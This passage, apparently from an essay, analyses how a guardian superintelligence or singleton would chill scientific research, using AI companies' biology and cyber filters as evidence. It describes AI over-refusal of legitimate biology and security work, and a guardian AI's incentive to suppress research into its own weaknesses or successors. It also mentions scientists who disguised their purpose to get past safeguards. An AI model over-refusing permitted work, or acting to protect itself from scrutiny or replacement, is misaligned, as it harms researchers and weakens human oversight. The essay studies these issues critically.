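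The Sysop would step in if, for example, someone tried to create a mind in order to abuse it, but it would not have to punish them. Yudkowsky imagined a man who dislikes interference and can do whatever he wants with any matter he controls, but gets an "illegal operation" error when he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he used it to argue that an all-powerful AI need not meddle. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he described a superintelligence that sets up better rules and then fades into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were".

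Yudkowsky's description of the Sysop has no separate rule about research, so a scientist could presumably do anything that did not harm others. He also thought a friendly AI should become a Sysop only if the results would be good. The AI would have a reason not to become one if the frustration of people who hated living under it outweighed the suffering it prevented. By the same reasoning, a large loss of useful research would count against becoming one.

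*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), proposed a less powerful but more intrusive system. The AI Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would delay the Singularity, the point at which superhuman AI transforms the world unpredictably, while people worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

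The Nanny would also have to prevent any technology that "would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals". This covers far more than engineered plagues, because its other goals include helping to abolish disease and scarcity. But Goertzel would give it a strong inhibition against doing anything a large majority of people would oppose, and have it listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals. He expected research to continue for the whole 200 years, and one of his premises is that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. The abstract of his later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

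*What is a Singleton?* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a broader category. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought such a machine might be almost undetectable in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. He valued singletons partly because they could prevent arms races in weapons that might cause human extinction. He did not list what research a singleton would forbid, but he expected that an agency with a big technological lead could stop others from catching up, especially in areas essential to its security.

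Some future inventions might let almost anyone destroy a city with ordinary materials. Punishment would come too late, and threats do not deter someone who is willing to die. The guardian would have to stop people in every country while they were still preparing, so it would also need to watch a lot of harmless work.

### The case for expecting the same restraint

Someone who worries about the effect of such a guardian on science could argue as follows:

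1. Nobody can resist the guardian or move out of its reach.
2. People cannot tell in advance exactly which research it will treat as dangerous.
3. People and institutions stay well back from a limit they cannot see clearly.
4. The work they give up as a result includes valuable research.

If all these premises are true, the world could lose much more under a guardian with a short list of forbidden things than the things on the list. The evidence from China, Russia and the Qing dynasty supports the last two premises for states that punish people. It is less clear that they would hold for an enforcer that works as differently from those states as Yudkowsky's Sysop.

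### An enforcer that does not need fear

People can often evade a state's prohibitions. Weibo ignored about one in six of the directives it received, and a historian who cannot publish in Beijing may be able to publish in Taipei. Nobody could evade a guardian AI in these ways, so its mistakes might do more damage than a government's.

A guardian AI's power would remove most of its reasons to frighten people. A government that catches few offenders has to punish them heavily to deter the rest. A guardian that could stop every attempt to build a plague would not need to deter anyone, so it could set the penalty at zero.

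Officials also benefit when their critics keep quiet. A guardian AI that exists to prevent plagues gains nothing when a historian drops a book or a chemist abandons a new battery, and is worse off if it cares about human welfare at all. So Perry Link's explanation of why officials keep their rules vague would not apply to it.

Research on the guardian itself may be an exception. Bostrom's singleton can prevent threats to its own supremacy, and Goertzel's Nanny has to prevent technologies that would interfere with its goals. Either might benefit if people stopped looking for its weaknesses or trying to build a stronger AI. Computer scientists could then be in much the same position as scholars who study the Chinese Communist Party.

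This is especially awkward under Goertzel's plan, because someone has to work out how to build the more intelligent AI that will eventually replace the Nanny, but an unauthorised AI of that kind is also the clearest threat to it. A researcher might not know whether the Nanny would treat her project as preparation for the handover or as an attempt to overthrow it.

### Asking before starting

Dangerous research is hard to separate from the rest. Goertzel discusses the futurist Ray Kurzweil's proposal to give up only selected technologies, and quotes him as saying that the hardest problem is how finely to draw the distinctions. Goertzel doubts that people can solve this without some kind of AI Nanny.

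A guardian AI could remove much of the uncertainty by answering questions. Nobody would tell Hong Kong's booksellers which books were illegal, and the physicists in Novosibirsk got no useful answer from the FSB. An AI could answer millions of people a day, immediately and in detail. If a biologist could get a binding answer about whether it would block an experiment, she would have no reason to avoid a permitted experiment just to be safe.

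The guardian could not always give a firm answer, though, because researchers do not know what they will find. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an announcement by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make people's blood pressure crash. Even a very intelligent guardian might have been able to say only that the work was safe so far. It might also have to withdraw permission later if a discovery elsewhere made the same work more dangerous.

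A guardian's answers can also give away something dangerous. If it forbids one experiment and allows a hundred similar ones, it reveals which of them leads towards a weapon. This would matter little if the guardian could stop every attempt to build the weapon, but people would still know the secret after a temporary guardian such as Goertzel's had gone. A guardian that planned to leave might therefore have a good reason to be vague.

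People would also have to believe the answers. Dmitry Kolker's family say that the FSB approved the lectures that led to his arrest. Goertzel conceded that nobody could specify the Nanny's goals precisely and that it might come to interpret them in ways its designers had not intended. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. People who agreed with them might not trust the Nanny's promises.

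Trust could grow faster than it does under a secretive state, however, because the guardian would answer so many questions. Scientists in Russia have no figures on how often approved projects are later stopped. If the guardian cleared 10,000 projects in a year and later stopped ten of them, everyone could see that a cleared project had about a 0.1 per cent chance of being stopped.

### Why an accurate guardian might still block safe work

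At the start of a project, a guardian AI would know only the probability that it would end in catastrophe, so it couldn't block just the catastrophic projects. Like a platform deciding whether to delete a post, it would have to weigh the harm of allowing something dangerous against the harm of blocking something safe. If missing a plague were a million times worse than blocking a safe project, it would make sense to block any project with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of causing a plague.

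Suppose a million projects each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a plague. On average, ten of them will. Even if the guardian forbids only plagues and estimates the odds correctly, it closes down the entire field by blocking all million projects, including about 999,990 that would have done no harm.

A guardian AI that could watch every laboratory might let all projects start and stop only the few that came close to producing something dangerous. It would block very little safe work, but the people it did stop would already have spent most of their money. Stopping projects earlier would waste less money but block more safe work.

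### A project that nobody would punish

A guardian AI can discourage people by blocking projects, even if it never punishes anyone. In an example with invented numbers, a project costs 10 at the outset and returns 15 if completed, but the guardian blocks it before completion with probability p. The average return is 15(1 − p), which exceeds the cost only if p is less than one third. If p is 40 per cent, the average return is 9, so a sensible investor stays away.

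Now suppose there are ten such projects, each with a 40 per cent chance of being blocked. Funding all ten would cost 100, and on average six would be allowed and return a total of 90. The investor therefore funds none of them, and the six projects that the guardian would have allowed never happen. If the guardian could identify those six at the start, the investor would pay 60 to fund them and get back 90.

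This investor faces no punishment and only wants to avoid losing money, so strictly speaking he is not practising self-censorship, but the six projects still disappear.

How likely a block has to be before it discourages the investor depends on the details:

| Situation | The project stops if the chance of a block is above |
|---|---|
| Original example | 33% |
| The guardian also imposes a fine of 20 | 14% |
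| The guardian blocks early, when the investor has spent only 2 | 71% |
| The completed project returns 100 instead of 15 | 90% |
| The guardian repays the 10 | No chance short of certainty stops it |

Abolishing punishment therefore helps a lot but does not solve the problem. Repaying what people had spent would solve it, at least where the loss is money. A guardian that helped to run the economy, like Goertzel's, could probably afford this, and nobody would profit from starting a hopeless project, since they would only get their own money back. But the guardian could not return the four years a doctoral student had spent on a thesis.

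The project that returns 100 goes ahead in most cases, but people would still give up some valuable research, because an investor counts only what he gets back himself. If a study of how viruses spread is worth 100 to the world and 15 to whoever pays for it, a 40 per cent chance of a block is enough to stop it. A lot of basic science is like this, because anyone can use the results. Some valuable work also has to come close to the danger. To make a live vaccine, for instance, scientists have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

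### What AI companies' filters have blocked

No guardian AI exists, but AI companies already try to prevent a few catastrophes by limiting what their models will help with. They use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. These filters restrict only one research tool, and scientists can still work without it. The filters are still useful evidence about how an enforcer behaves when it fears a catastrophe and cannot easily tell who is dangerous.

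In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with a new model. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes the company as saying that it was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses rather than block every one. Some users could get a model without the filters if they passed a manual check of whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they had followed Anthropic's policies and how well they protected information.

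The next year Anthropic released a much more capable model, Claude Fable 5, and blocked almost all questions about biology. It judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it had not yet built a filter precise enough to separate harmful requests from useful ones. It knew this would frustrate many legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes the company as accepting a flood of false positives.

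Anthropic calls the harmless requests that it blocks out of caution a "safety margin". Here the enforcer keeps the margin, whereas under vague prohibitions scholars and firms keep it themselves. One would expect this from an enforcer that thinks missing a dangerous request is far worse than blocking a harmless one. When people asked about biology, Fable 5 passed their questions to Opus 5, a less capable model, and the company did not punish them for asking.

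In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology filter, which cut the number of questions passed to Opus 5 by about 85 per cent. This mainly helped doctors and people with everyday questions about health or schoolwork. Scientists working closest to dangerous subjects gained least, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

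Security researchers had a similar experience. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September 2026, reports that users of its programming tool could expect about 60 per cent fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filter, partly because the rule now let people use the model to find flaws in software, but not to write programs that exploit them. The model still redirected requests for penetration testing, in which a security expert attacks a system with its owner's permission to test its security.

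These percentages measure improvement and do not show how often the filters stop legitimate research. If a filter had wrongly stopped 20 per cent of biologists' requests, then after an 85 per cent reduction 3 per cent would still be stopped. If it had stopped nearly all of them, about 15 per cent would still be stopped. The reduction is also an average across users, so a virologist may see almost no change.

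### How researchers responded

In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe what the filters are like to use. In one week, Claude Opus refused questions about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. In September 2026 they asked several models to research how a laboratory method for clinical metagenomics works, and why it works best in very salty conditions. Clinical metagenomics identifies the microbes in a patient's sample from their DNA. The method uses saponin, a soap-like substance, to break open human cells so that an enzyme can remove the human DNA.

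Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, and Quick, an expert on the subject, gave the answer 75 per cent. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also answered, and the best two scored 85 per cent. One of those answers cost five cents.

This is a single question, so it does not show how often filters refuse such requests. Several other models answered it well, which shows that a refusal can be pointless. Constantinides and Quick stuck with the subject, complained in public, and advised colleagues whose field might trigger the filter to have a backup model ready.

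People living under a guardian would have no backup. The filters are therefore good evidence that an enforcer with a short list of feared catastrophes may block far more than the list suggests, but poor evidence that scientists would also avoid research that the enforcer would allow. Neither Anthropic nor Constantinides and Quick describe anyone abandoning a line of research because of a filter.

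Scientists might become more cautious under some conditions. According to TIME, Anthropic removes users who persistently try to get round its safeguards. A biologist whose harmless question was refused might rephrase it once and then stop, in case a third attempt looked like an attack. This is a guess about how people would behave, but if it is right, even a mild penalty could deter scientists from asking questions that the company would have been happy to answer.

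Judging people's intentions is also difficult for the enforcer. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked several accounts that had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In a CNN article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips (2026) reports that the company found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in 30 days. The people in its five case studies were working scientists, one of whom wanted help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. They had evaded the company's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, but Anthropic could not be certain that they meant harm.

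A guardian AI would know far more than a company that sees only what people type. It could look inside the laboratory and might find out what the scientists planned to do with the virus. That knowledge would spare some innocent researchers. But even well-meaning scientists can have accidents, so the guardian might still stop some borderline experiments.

### Universities, funders and insurers

AI companies have tried to help legitimate researchers through access schemes. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals a version of its model with looser biology safeguards, and its Cyber Verification Program does something similar for people who defend computer systems. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.1, the less restricted version was available only to certain organisations in the United States, and the life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants.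 OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its normal safeguards can cause "high friction" for some useful research. It offers wider access to selected institutions that have a service agreement with it, after considering factors such as their biosafety controls.

These schemes grant access based on who is asking rather than on each question, so they help people at well-known institutions more than those who work alone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters, recommends in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that companies use transparent and consistent criteria to decide who is legitimate. A university that does not know the criteria might forbid its staff to ask about anything risky, so that everyone else does not lose access because of one careless researcher. Jaguar Logistics turned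 away certain bookshops for a similar reason. There is no evidence yet that universities have imposed such bans.

Most of the pressure on universities and funders to be so cautious would be gone under a guardian that stopped dangerous experiments itself. It would not need universities to stop them and would have no reason to punish universities that failed to, so they would not face the kind of liability that Chinese platforms do.

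Funders could still steer researchers away from the limit, even without fear. They usually have more good proposals than money, so they lose little by turning one down. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. The first returns 15, and the guardian will certainly allow it. The second returns 15.5 but has a 5 per cent chance of being blocked, which lowers its average return to about 14.7. The funder chooses the first. If every funder does the same, the world does as much research as before, but less of it is near the limit.

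Insurance might help a small company that could not survive the loss of 10. The company might pay an insurer 1 to cover a 10 per cent chance of a block, and it would then lose only 1 if the guardian stopped its project. Insurance would not make the project with a 40 per cent chance of a block worthwhile, because a fair premium would be 4 and the investor would lose money on average. An insurer that had trouble estimating the chances might also refuse to cover a whole field, and a university that required insurance would then stop its work in that field.

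University administrators' behavior would depend on what their colleagues blamed them for. An administrator who approves a project that the guardian later stops may have to explain the wasted money, but nobody complains about a discovery that was never made. He therefore has a reason to reject anything doubtful, even though the guardian will never punish him. If the guardian answered questions immediately, he could send it every proposal and approve whatever it cleared. Sending everything to the FSB delayed papers at the Moscow biology institute, but sending everything to the guardian would cause almost no delay if it answered within a second.

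### Would people try to please the guardian?

Fear is only one reason people do more than an enforcer asks. Some, like Arthur Greiser, hope for a reward. A guardian that handed out no jobs, money or praise would give ambitious people little reason to compete for its approval. Yudkowsky's Sysop fits this description fairly well. Goertzel's Nanny would give them more reason to compete, since it would help provide housing and other goods and would be open to suggestions about what its goals really meant. A company might suggest, for example, that a rival's technology was a threat.

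Ambitious people could also seek rewards from one another. A university might close its virology department to look responsible to donors, or a politician might promise to ban everything the guardian "really" opposes. The guardian would not have asked for either. It could say publicly that it had no objection to virology, which would embarrass anyone who claimed to speak for it. But the department might stay closed if the donors had their own reasons for disliking virology.

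A guardian AI that is supposed to let people run their own affairs would have to let a university be as cautious as it liked, because overruling the university would mean interfering in those affairs. But the guardian could still provide information, such as how many of the proposals each university rejected last year were safe. This would measure excessive caution, as China's chatbot standard does, but no university would have to meet a target.

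### How anyone would notice what was missing

Researchers have often compared places or subjects under different pressures to detect work that people gave up, as in the study of the Qing book bans. If a guardian AI ruled the whole world, researchers would have no country outside its influence to use for comparison.

Bostrom raised a related worry about singletons, meaning worlds under a single authority. When one country stagnates today, others may overtake it, its people can leave, and it can copy inventions made abroad. A singleton would have none of these protections. He suggested that a good singleton might preserve different societies within it to reduce the risk of stagnation.

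A guardian could use such differences to test its own effect on science. It might tell laboratories in one region that it would block projects early and compensate them, and those in another that it would wait until the danger was clear. If the second region produced far more research on viruses and had no more close calls, the guardian would have good evidence that early blocking was preventing too much research. The test would require accepting slightly more risk in one region, which a guardian built to put preventing catastrophes above almost everything else might refuse to do.

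A guardian with worldwide surveillance could also count the proposals that people wrote and then abandoned, and tell those people which ones it would have allowed. It would have much more trouble counting the projects that a student never thought of because nobody at her university still worked on the subject.
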